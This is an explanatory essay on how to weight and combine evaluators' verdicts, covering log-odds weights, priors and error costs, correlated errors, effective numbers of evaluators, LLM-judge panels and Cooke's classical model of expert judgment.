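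A small improvement in one evaluator can change everyone's influence. When her reliability reaches 60.9%, the better rule switches between following the best evaluator and taking a majority. At that point, both rules are right exactly 70% of the time, so a decision-maker who misjudges her reliability slightly and picks the wrong rule loses little accuracy.

In general, one evaluator should decide alone if her weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others. An evaluator who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, but not six. Simple majority is the best rule when all the evaluators are equally reliable, or close enough in reliability that any majority outweighs the rest.

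Grofman and colleagues suggest, based on work they had not yet published, that the best weights add little to simple majority in large groups. That seems plausible when most members are competent, since both methods are then nearly always right, but it can't be true of every large group. If two evaluators are right 90% of the time and 99 others guess, a simple majority is right about 56% of the time, while a vote that gives the guessers zero weight is right 90% of the time.

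### Prior odds and the cost of each mistake

So far both answers have been equally likely at the start and both mistakes equally bad. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, drop both assumptions by adding two terms to the sum. The decision-maker should choose yes if:

(weight for yes − weight for no) + ln(prior odds of yes) + ln(cost of a wrong no ÷ cost of a wrong yes) > 0

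The cost of a mistake here means how much worse it is than the correct choice would have been in the same situation.

Suppose one such spot in ten is cancer. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and their logarithm is −2.20. This has the same effect as adding a sixth specialist who is right 90% of the time and votes no. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, the cost term is +2.20 and the two terms cancel, so the doctor can use the panel's weighted vote as before. If missing a cancer is only twice as bad, the cost term is 0.69 and the vote for cancer must win by more than 1.50.

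Another way to apply the rule is to work out the probability of cancer and compare it with the biopsy thresholds given earlier, which are 10% for the first cost ratio and one in three for the second.

| Two strong specialists | Three weak specialists | Probability of cancer | Biopsy if a miss is 9 times as bad? | Biopsy if a miss is twice as bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | All no | 73% | Yes | Yes |
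| Split | All yes | 27% | Yes | No |
| Split | Two yes, one no | 14% | Yes | No |
| Split | One yes, two no | 7% | No | No |
| Both no | All yes | 0.5% | No | No |

The specialists' weights are the same in both of the last two columns. *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* (Dietrich, 2006) shows that the weights don't depend on priors or on how bad each kind of error is. They follow from the weaker principle that if one set of verdicts leads the group to choose yes, any set that makes yes at least as probable should do so too. So colleagues who can't agree on how bad a missed cancer is can still agree on how to weight the specialists, and only have to settle the threshold.

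When all the evaluators are equally reliable, unequal priors or unequally harmful errors call for a larger majority. Suppose twelve jurors are each right 80% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The jury should convict only if the odds of guilt exceed 10 to 1. Each vote in the margin multiplies the odds by 4, so a margin of two raises them to 16 to 1, and the jury should convict on a vote of seven to five. A hundred such jurors could convict by 51 to 49, though such a close vote would cast doubt on the assumptions.

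When the prior strongly favors one answer, following the majority can be less accurate than always choosing that answer. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's *On the significance of the prior of a correct decision in committees* gives conditions under which relying on the prior alone beats a simple majority, even if all members are equally able. For instance, suppose that yes is correct 90% of the time and three evaluators are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 78.4% of the time, while always choosing yes is right 90% of the time. The best rule is to choose yes unless all three say no, which is right 91.0% of the time. If the prior odds were 20 to 1 in favor of yes, even three noes would not change the answer, so there would be no reason to ask the evaluators.

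### Evaluators who err more in one direction

A single reliability figure is not enough for an evaluator who makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Suppose a cautious specialist says "cancer" for 95% of the spots that are cancer (her hit rate) but also for 50% of the harmless ones (her false-alarm rate). Her verdicts have these likelihood ratios:

- "yes": 0.95/0.50 = 1.9
- "no": 0.05/0.50 = 0.1

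From even odds, her "yes" raises the probability of cancer to only 66%, while her "no" lowers it to 9%. She therefore needs two weights, 0.64 for a "yes" and 2.30 for a "no". *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) extended the optimal rule to evaluators like her.

If half the spots were cancer, she would be right 72.5% of the time overall. A doctor who knew only that figure would put the probability of cancer at 72.5% after her "yes" and 27.5% after her "no", trusting the "yes" a little too much and the "no" far too little.

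A second, strict specialist says "cancer" for only 50% of cancers and 5% of harmless spots. His "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 10 and his "no" a ratio of about 0.53. If both specialists say yes, the odds become 19 to 1, and if both say no, they become 1 to 19. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel exactly and leave the odds unchanged, whichever of them said yes. The most common disagreement, in which she says yes and he says no, occurs for almost half of all spots because his threshold for saying "cancer" is higher than hers.

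The same method works when evaluators can abstain or choose from phrases such as "rather sure", as Dietrich allows. The decision-maker needs to know how often the evaluator gives each response when the true answer is yes and how often when it is no. If a specialist abstains on 10% of cancers and 30% of harmless spots, her abstention divides the odds of cancer by three.

### Evaluators who are usually wrong

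An evaluator with a reliability of 0.5 has a weight of ln(1), which is zero. Her "yes" is equally likely whether the correct answer is yes or no, so it doesn't change the odds. The specialist who calls every spot harmless also has a weight of zero.

An evaluator who is right only 20% of the time is much more useful than one who is right half the time. Her "yes" multiplies the odds for yes by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, just as a "no" from an evaluator who is right 80% of the time would. Her weight is −1.39, so the decision-maker should count her verdicts in reverse. She may have misread the instructions and swapped "yes" and "no".

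Grofman and colleagues consider a panel with reliabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0. A simple majority is right 64% of the time, and a unanimous verdict is always wrong. But anyone who knew the reliabilities could be right every time by reversing the third evaluator's verdict.

Reversing someone's vote makes sense only when the votes are evidence about a fact. In a dispute over working hours, where votes express preferences, it would mean giving a person the opposite of what she asked for. Even on questions of fact, the decision-maker needs good evidence that the evaluator is worse than chance. Someone who is right 55% of the time will get nine or fewer answers right out of twenty about a quarter of the time. Reversing her verdicts because of such a record would make them right only 45% of the time.

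## Discounting evaluators who make the same mistakes

The log-odds weights count every verdict as separate evidence. Suppose the odds of "yes" start even, and two specialists who are each right 90% of the time both say "yes". If their errors are independent, the odds rise to 81 to 1. If they always err together, the second "yes" adds nothing, and the odds rise only to 9 to 1.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. To find out where, the doctor can take past cases with known answers, write 1 for each wrong verdict and 0 for each right one, and calculate the correlation between the two specialists' lists. She has to correlate the errors rather than the verdicts, since two good specialists often agree because they are both right.

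| Correlation of errors | Odds for yes when both say yes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 43 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 26 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two specialists' errors nearly halves the odds that they are right when they agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 1 case in 100, so a few shared mistakes are enough to double that rate.

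### Why errors coincide

In the chapter *Jury Theorems* of the *Routledge Handbook of Social Epistemology*, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann trace correlated errors to common causes. A guilty defendant's friendly face can mislead every juror, and a hot courtroom can make them all judge worse.

In theory, we can restore independence by considering only cases with the same evidence and conditions. But then the evaluators may no longer be right more than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on security footage. Nearly every attentive juror will get this case wrong, so adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

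Suppose 90% of scans are clear and each specialist judges 80% of these correctly. The other 10% are misleading, and each specialist judges only 20% of these correctly. The specialists' errors are independent within each kind of scan. Each specialist is right 74% overall. If their errors were also independent across all scans, a majority of five specialists would be right 88.6% of the time, but it is right only 85.4% of the time. A panel of hundreds would get nearly all the clear scans right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy could never exceed 90%.

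Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a jury theorem for such situations. It assumes that questions on which an evaluator has a 70% chance of being right are at least as common as questions on which the chance is 30%, and likewise for every other pair of chances that add up to 100%. Under this assumption, accuracy still increases with group size, but it approaches a limit below 100% unless the evaluators are better than chance on every question.

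If the doctor knows what evidence the specialists share, she can count it once. Suppose a scan, a blood test and the patient's history independently multiply the odds of cancer by 4, 3 and 2. Starting from even odds, a specialist who has seen the scan and the blood test reports 12 to 1, and a colleague who has seen the scan and the history reports 8 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 96 to 1, which counts the scan twice. Dividing by 4 gives the correct figure, 24 to 1. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this problem, with examples of both numerical estimates and yes-or-no evidence. Usually, though, the decision-maker can't list everything the evaluators share and has to estimate the overlap from their errors.

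### The effective number of evaluators

The average of k independent measurements has an error variance of 1/k times that of a single measurement, if all are equally precise. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is instead (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of a single measurement. To find how many independent measurements would do equally well, we set this equal to 1/n and solve for n:

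effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. When the pairs have different correlations, people use the average for r.

| Actual number | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

If nine evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the doctor would gain much more from halving that correlation than from hiring 91 more evaluators of the same kind.

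Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits on the precision of dependent estimates and found them "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, also calculated how many independent experts a dependent group is equivalent to. He gave an exact number in some cases and only upper and lower bounds in others.

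The formula is only a rough guide for majority votes. It works well in the example with misleading scans, where the errors have a correlation of 0.17 and the ceiling is 5.9 specialists. The majority's maximum accuracy there is 90%, which is between that of a majority of five independent specialists (88.6%) and a majority of seven (92.0%).

But the formula fails in a model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, in which each voter follows an opinion leader with a fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. Suppose everyone's own judgment is right 80% of the time and each voter follows the leader 30% of the time. The voters' errors then have a correlation of 0.09, so the formula implies that a group of any size is worth at most about 11 independent voters. Yet the majority of a large enough group is almost always right, because each voter still has a 56% chance of voting correctly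 when the leader is wrong. The majority's accuracy stops approaching 100% as the group grows only if voters follow the leader at least 37.5% of the time. So the same average correlation can do very different amounts of damage, depending on whether the shared influence can mislead most of the group at once.

### Why a weight can be negative

When evaluators report numbers, the decision-maker can look for the weighted average with the smallest error variance. Suppose a senior and a junior radiologist both measure a nodule, and neither is biased. The senior's error variance is V₁ and the junior's is V₂. Their covariance C is the correlation of their errors multiplied by both standard deviations. If the senior gets weight w and the junior 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is:

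w²V₁ + (1 − w)²V₂ + 2w(1 − w)C

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives:

w = (V₂ − C) / (V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

With variances of 1 and 4, the standard deviations are 1 and 2. If the correlation is 0.8, C is 1.6. The senior's weight is therefore 2.4/1.8, or 4/3, and the junior's is −1/3. If the senior measures 10 mm and the junior 13 mm, the best estimate is 4/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 13, or 9 mm, which is lower than either measurement.

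The junior's measurement gets a negative weight because the two tend to err in the same direction, but the junior errs further. When the senior measures 1 mm too high, the junior measures 1.6 mm too high on average. A junior measurement well above the senior's therefore suggests that both are too high, so the negative weight lowers the estimate.

| Correlation | Best weight for the junior | Variance of the combined error |
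|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 0.54 |

The junior's weight becomes negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.5 here. If the two were equally precise, each would get a weight of one half regardless of the correlation.

These weights are fragile because the doctor has to estimate the correlation. With 20 past cases and a true correlation of 0.8, her estimate could easily fall between 0.55 and 0.92. Even if she knew both variances exactly, the junior's weight could be anything from −0.04 to about −0.6. If she gives the junior a weight of −1/3 and the true correlation is only 0.5, the error variance is 1.33, which is worse than ignoring the junior.

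Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, finds that the combined result is "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". Clemen and Winkler (1986) warn that estimates of the variances and covariances can be unstable without a lot of data, especially when correlations are high. High correlations also produce negative weights, and Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) find that small estimation errors can change the weights and the forecast a lot in just the region where negative weights are best.

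Forecasters therefore often replace negative weights with zero. In the example, this means using the senior's measurement alone, which raises the variance from 0.80 to 1 if the doctor's estimate of the correlation is right, but protects her if the true correlation is lower. *Too similar to combine?* accepts that the practice has merits but argues that it isn't optimal.

*Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* goes further and recommends a simple average. It reports that estimated weights were often too unstable to beat the average, both in simulations and in forecasts of US national output from four well-known forecasters. That advice suits forecasters of similar precision. A simple average of the two radiologists' measurements would have a variance of 2.05, twice that of the senior's measurement alone, so here the doctor should drop the junior's measurement.

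### When unanimity is a bad sign

Errors can also be negatively correlated, so that one evaluator is more likely to be right when another is wrong. In an example by Shapley and Grofman, one of three evaluators is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. Each of the other two is independently right with the same high probability, say 90%. A unanimous verdict must then be wrong, because the evaluator who is certain to be wrong agrees with it.

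Each evaluator is equally likely to be the one who is wrong, so each has a reliability of 60%. Three independent evaluators with that reliability would reach a correct majority 64.8% of the time, but these three do so 81% of the time. The correlation of their errors is −0.375, so by the formula they are equivalent to 12 independent evaluators. The doctor can do slightly better by following the majority when the evaluators split and reversing their verdict when they are unanimous, which is right 82% of the time.

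No set of weights can reproduce that rule, because adding votes to one side of a weighted vote never makes that side lose. Shapley and Grofman show when weighted voting is best for a panel of interchangeable members. For every possible majority size, it must be more likely that exactly that many members are right than that exactly that many are wrong. A decision-maker with a long record can check this by counting how often five-to-nothing, four-to-one and three-to-two verdicts were correct.

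The example also works if the two better evaluators are right only 75% of the time. Each of the three is then right half the time, so their log-odds weights are all zero and no single verdict is evidence by itself. But the rule that reverses unanimous verdicts is still right 62.5% of the time, because the combination of verdicts does carry information.

For positively correlated evaluators, Shapley and Grofman suggest a simpler method. The decision-maker sorts the evaluators into blocs whose members may err together but err independently of other blocs. She finds the best rule within each bloc, measures how reliable the bloc's verdict is, and gives the bloc a log-odds weight as if it were a single voter. Shapley and Grofman expect this to work well even if the blocs are slightly correlated.

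Suppose three of the five specialists had the same teacher and always give the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time. The other two are independent and each right 70% of the time. The three say yes and the two say no. If the doctor treated all five as independent, she would put the odds for yes at about 12 to 1. Counted as one vote, the three have a weight of 1.39, while the other two have 0.85 each, or 1.69 together, so the odds are about 1.4 to 1 for no.

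Blocs also matter when their members err in opposite directions. Shapley and Grofman consider nine voters in three independent districts, with each district like the panel in which one member is certain to be wrong. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time. Taking a majority in each district and then a majority of the districts raises this to 90.5%.

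### Nine AI judges worth about two

Developers often use language models to judge the output of other models, and some use panels of models, hoping that their errors will differ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether they do, using nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In the main dataset, each item has two statements, and the judge must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

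On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of independent judges was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more similar judges could not raise it above about 2.6. On the other two datasets, the effective number was 2.35 and 2.48. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items of the main dataset, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

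| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Second | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Third | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because the best judge is easy to identify only in hindsight. Still, a decision-maker with a labelled sample could have found a single judge that did better than the panel on two of the three datasets, at a fraction of the cost.

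Choosing models from different developers didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94.

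Part of the correlation could come from the answer key. If the key is wrong about an item, every judge who answers it correctly is marked wrong, so these false errors coincide. If judges whose actual errors are independent are right 90% of the time on two-way questions, and 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.39, the same as in Kohli's main dataset. The people who labelled that dataset often disagreed, and on 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, the most common human answer had less than half of the labels.

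But the answer key probably doesn't fully explain the low effective number. On 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, it was still only 2.67. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice doesn't depend on a vote among annotators.

Kohli estimates that human panels had effective numbers of 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 on the three datasets, about twice those of the models. The comparison favors the people because the answer key is their majority answer, so a mistake that most of them share is scored as correct, while one that most of the models share counts against the models. Kohli also had no records of individual people's errors, so the estimate comes from drawing ten labels at random for each item and treating the annotators as interchangeable. Using ten labels rather than nine makes little difference, but a fixed panel of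 ten people might have shared habits that random draws would miss.

A high effective number doesn't make a panel accurate, either. Nine people who judge by tossing coins have independent errors and an effective number of nine. If people make more careless mistakes than models do, their errors will be less correlated for that reason alone.

### Modelling the dependence

In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) try to improve the verdict by using the dependence between judges. An *Ising model*, which comes from physics, assigns a probability to every pattern of votes. It has one number for each judge's tendency to say yes and one for each pair of judges, which raises or lowers the probability that both say yes.

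In the simpler version, the pair numbers are the same whichever answer is correct, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with different weights than for independent judges. In the fuller version, the pair numbers depend on the correct answer, so the best rule also has to count particular pairs of yes votes as evidence.

Balasubramanian and colleagues illustrate the simpler version with three imaginary judges, A, B and C. A and C tend to vote alike, while B tends to differ from both. In one case, A says no and B and C say yes. A decision-maker who starts from even odds, knows how often each judge says yes and assumes the judges are independent would put the probability of yes at 96.8%, when the correct figure is 3.8%.

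B's vote causes much of the error. On its own, a yes from B multiplies the odds for yes by about 14, but once the votes of A and C are known, it divides the odds by about 8. This is the same effect as the junior radiologist's negative weight. The example is extreme, and this pattern of votes would occur only about once in 400 cases. Over all patterns, the mistaken assumption lowers accuracy from 86.2% to 83.8%.

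The fuller version can find information even when individual votes contain none. Suppose each judge says yes half the time whichever answer is correct. When the correct answer is no, the votes divide about evenly, but when it is yes, nearly all the judges vote the same way, either for yes or for no. Each vote alone is uninformative, so a method that assumes independence will ignore them all. With enough judges, a rule that chooses yes whenever the vote is lopsided will almost always be right. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this, and show that a method that assumes independence can also keep failing when each judge is somewhat better than chance.

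They then tested six language models on three tasks: deciding whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a news summary is correct. They fitted each weighted method without using the correct answers.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Simpler Ising model | Fuller Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
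| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The fuller model needs a lot of data because six judges form 15 pairs, and each pair needs one number for each possible answer. The results in the table come from the largest training samples, which had 1,000 to 3,000 items. For the summaries, this left only about 100 of the 1,100 items for testing, although averaging over 20 random trials makes the result somewhat steadier.

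### Do the two studies conflict?

Kohli argues that the problem is the judges rather than the method of combining their judgments, and that no weighting scheme could make the panel worth three independent votes. But Balasubramanian and colleagues gained 8 to 10 percentage points over a simple majority by changing only how they combined the judgments.

The measurements are compatible. Kohli mainly argues that the panel hardly ever beats its best member, while Balasubramanian and colleagues compare their models only with majority votes. An Ising model could beat the majority vote by 10 points and still do no better than the best of the six judges. The studies also used different tasks and partly different models.

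But Kohli's claim about weighting schemes is stronger than the evidence for it. One method tested weights each judge by its accuracy, which ranged from 64% to 72% on the main dataset. These weights are so similar that they could only break ties, and there were only 11 ties in 1,000 items, so the gain of just 0.2 points in accuracy isn't surprising. Another method infers the judges' reliability from their agreement, which shared errors can distort. It did worse than a simple majority on the main dataset.

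Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations. They beat majority vote by 0.4 to 1.4 points on three of four datasets but scored 2.5 points lower on the fourth, which fits the earlier work on unstable weights. Unlike the fuller Ising model, none of Kohli's methods lets the dependence between evaluators vary with the correct answer. The effective number can't rule out gains from a model that does, because it depends only on the average correlation and describes what a simple average can achieve.

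The obvious test is to fit the Ising models to Kohli's data and to report the best single judge for the other study's three tasks. Anyone considering paying for a panel can run a smaller check. Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after 200 to 300 items with known answers. A sample of that size would also give a first idea of whether the panel is more accurate than its best judge, as long as the decision-maker picks that judge on one half of the sample and compares it with the panel on the other.

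## Estimating reliability from a track record

The log-odds weights require a reliability for each specialist, and the doctor usually has to estimate it from cases with known answers. Suppose a specialist was right about 14 of 20 such cases, which suggests a reliability of 70%. Someone who tossed a coin would get 14 or more right about 6% of the time, and someone who is right 85% of the time would get 14 or fewer about 7% of the time. So the record is consistent with a wide range of reliabilities.

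The choice of cases matters too. Surgeons mainly remove spots that look suspicious, so a doctor who relies on surgical results will rarely learn that a "harmless" verdict was wrong. A specialist who misses many cancers could therefore have an excellent record. A better test gives all the specialists the same set of past scans, from patients whom doctors followed for years regardless of the first reading.

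### How many questions it takes

Suppose one specialist is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and the doctor wants evidence that they differ. She accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). If they judge separate sets of cases, the usual formula for the number of cases each must judge is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

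The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, n is 7.84 × 0.45/0.01, or roughly 350.

| Reliabilities | Questions each |
|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | about 30 |
| 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 70% and 60% | about 350 |
| 65% and 60% | about 1,470 |

With 20 cases each, the specialist who is right 60% of the time would get the higher score about a fifth of the time. The doctor can save effort by giving both specialists the same cases, because both will tend to get the same hard ones wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, about 210 shared cases are enough.

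### Voting with estimated reliabilities

The doctor can weight two specialists differently without first proving that they differ in reliability. The simplest method is to put each one's observed success rate into the log-odds formula, but this gives infinite weight to a specialist who has been right five times out of five. That specialist then outvotes everyone else, even though a specialist who is right only 60% of the time has an 8% chance of such a record.

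Berend and Kontorovich compare this "plug-in" weight with a cautious weight, which is the success rate minus one half, and a Bayesian weight, which starts from a prior belief about the evaluator's reliability. If every reliability from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian weight is ln((right + 1)/(wrong + 1)), as if each evaluator had already answered two more questions, one correctly and one incorrectly.

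| Record | Plug-in | Cautious | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right out of 5 | infinite | 0.50 | 1.79 |
| 7 right out of 10 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 70 right out of 100 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

No method is best for every set of true reliabilities, but the Bayesian weights are right most often on average if the prior is correct and the evaluators' errors are independent. Berend and Kontorovich simulated panels of five evaluators. When they drew the reliabilities at random from the whole range, the Bayesian weights always did best, and the plug-in weights needed about 60 answered questions per evaluator to overtake the cautious ones. When they instead chose the reliabilities least favourable to the cautious weights, the plug-in weights led from about 13 questions.

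A prior spread evenly over the whole range of accuracy treats half of all evaluators as worse than chance, which is too pessimistic for trained specialists. A doctor who expects specialists to be right about 70% of the time could start each one's record at seven right answers and three wrong ones. Five correct verdicts in a row would then raise a specialist's weight from 0.85 to 1.39.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

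When evaluators report numbers, a simple average is often more accurate than one with weights estimated from their past errors, even though the best weights can't in theory do worse than equal ones. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. Error in the estimated weights explains much of it.

Suppose two forecasters make independent, unbiased errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. A simple average of their forecasts has an error variance of 0.550. If the decision-maker knew the variances exactly, she could use the ideal weights (about 55% and 45%) and reduce this to 0.545, an improvement of less than 1%. If she instead estimates the variances from n past forecasts, the error in her weights adds about 0.54/n to the error variance. With 20 past forecasts, it adds 0.027, about six times the reduction from ideal weights. She needs about 120 past forecasts before her weights do better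 than equal ones.

If two evaluators' errors have variances of 1 and 4, the simple average has a variance of 1.25, and the ideal weights reduce it to 0.80. In that case, a handful of past forecasts is enough to justify unequal weights. Equal weights are hard to improve on when evaluators are similar or their records are short. Estimating correlations as well makes the estimated weights even less stable.

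The records in real surveys also have gaps. None of the inflation forecasters sampled in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) took part in every quarter, and the paper describes equal weighting as difficult to outperform in practice. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) reports that methods based only on past performance were relatively weak on a survey of professional economic forecasters, but not on data from a forecasting competition. It suggests the survey's changing membership may be the reason.

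### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for weighting experts by their record is Roger Cooke's *classical model*. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists applications to nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Experts in these fields often have to estimate quantities that nobody will observe for years, so the analyst first tests them on other questions. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) sets out the steps.

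**Calibration questions.** The analyst asks each expert roughly ten questions from the expert's field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) advises making these questions similar to the real questions in content and format, and neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard.

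Suppose the doctor shows three specialists scans of ten nodules that surgeons have since measured. For each nodule, each specialist gives three diameters. The specialist thinks the true diameter has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The three diameters form four intervals, and if the specialist's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into them in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

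| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Specialist A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Specialist B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

**Statistical accuracy.** For each specialist, the doctor compares the observed share s in each interval with the expected share p:

T = 2 × (number of questions) × sum of s ln(s/p)

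Empty intervals contribute zero. T is 0.89 for A, 3.56 for B and 15.0 for C. Each specialist's accuracy score is the probability that a specialist whose stated probabilities are right would get a T at least as large. The doctor reads the scores from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, and they are 0.83 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.002 for C. C is badly overconfident, because six of the ten true values lie outside C's ranges, which should contain 90% of them.

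**Information.** A specialist could get a good accuracy score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also measures how concentrated her probabilities are. The analyst takes the smallest range that includes every expert's values and the true one, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. Suppose this gives 4 to 28 mm for one nodule, and A's three values are 6, 10 and 16 mm. These values split the range into four intervals, which cover 8%, 17%, 25% and 50% of it. Her probabilities for them are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Her information score for this nodule is the sum of p ln(p/r) over the intervals, where p is an interval's probability and r is its share of the range. This comes to 0.57. The doctor averages these scores over the ten nodules. Suppose the averages are 0.6 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.7 for C.

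The doctor multiplies each person's two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a cutoff, and scales the remaining products to add up to 1.

| | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 61% |
| B | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 39% |
| C | 0.002 | 1.7 | 0.003 | 0 |

She then uses the weights to average the specialists' probabilities for the nodule she cares about. If A, B and C put the chance that it is wider than 15 mm at 20%, 5% and 50%, the weighted average is 14%, compared with 25% if the weights were equal.

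The "optimised" version, one of several ways to choose the cutoff, tries different cutoffs, scores each resulting combination as if it were another expert, and keeps the one with the highest product of accuracy and information scores. According to Cooke, this typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. A high information score can't make up for poor accuracy, because information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

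Accuracy scores also change a lot with small changes in the data. A and B differ by the position of a single nodule, yet if A had B's counts, her weight would fall from 61% to 38%. Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but defends using ten as a compromise that doesn't overburden them.

The accuracy score also assumes that the calibration questions are independent. If one surgeon measured all ten nodules 2 mm too large, every specialist's estimates would look too small. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated dependent questions and found that a test at the 5% level wrongly rejected up to 68% of experts whose probabilities were right. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though conclusions about individual experts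 depended on how Calleo modelled the dependence.

### The dispute over performance weights

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights had a higher product of accuracy and information than equal weights in all but one study, and the product was typically 3.4 times as high. This was an easy test for performance weights, because they were evaluated on the same questions used to set them.

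Robert Clemen raised this objection in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the remaining questions, and used those weights to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and the other says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weights, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, so the combined forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance.

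The example depends on an evenly balanced record. Suppose the analyst tosses a fair coin twice. Half the time the results differ, and Clemen's method gives each removed toss a probability of 32%. When they match, it gives each 68%. The average is 50%, the same as for a new toss, so in this simple case the method isn't biased overall. But Cooke's accuracy score isn't a simple average over questions, so it could still have some bias.

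In another test, Cooke took 13 studies with at least 16 questions each and used each half of a study's questions to set weights for the other half. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins, and for 20 or more it is 0.0047. The two comparisons from each study also aren't independent, because they involve the same experts. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two, and won one and lost one in the remaining two. If we count only the 11 studies with a clear winner, the probability of nine or more wins by chance is about 0.03.

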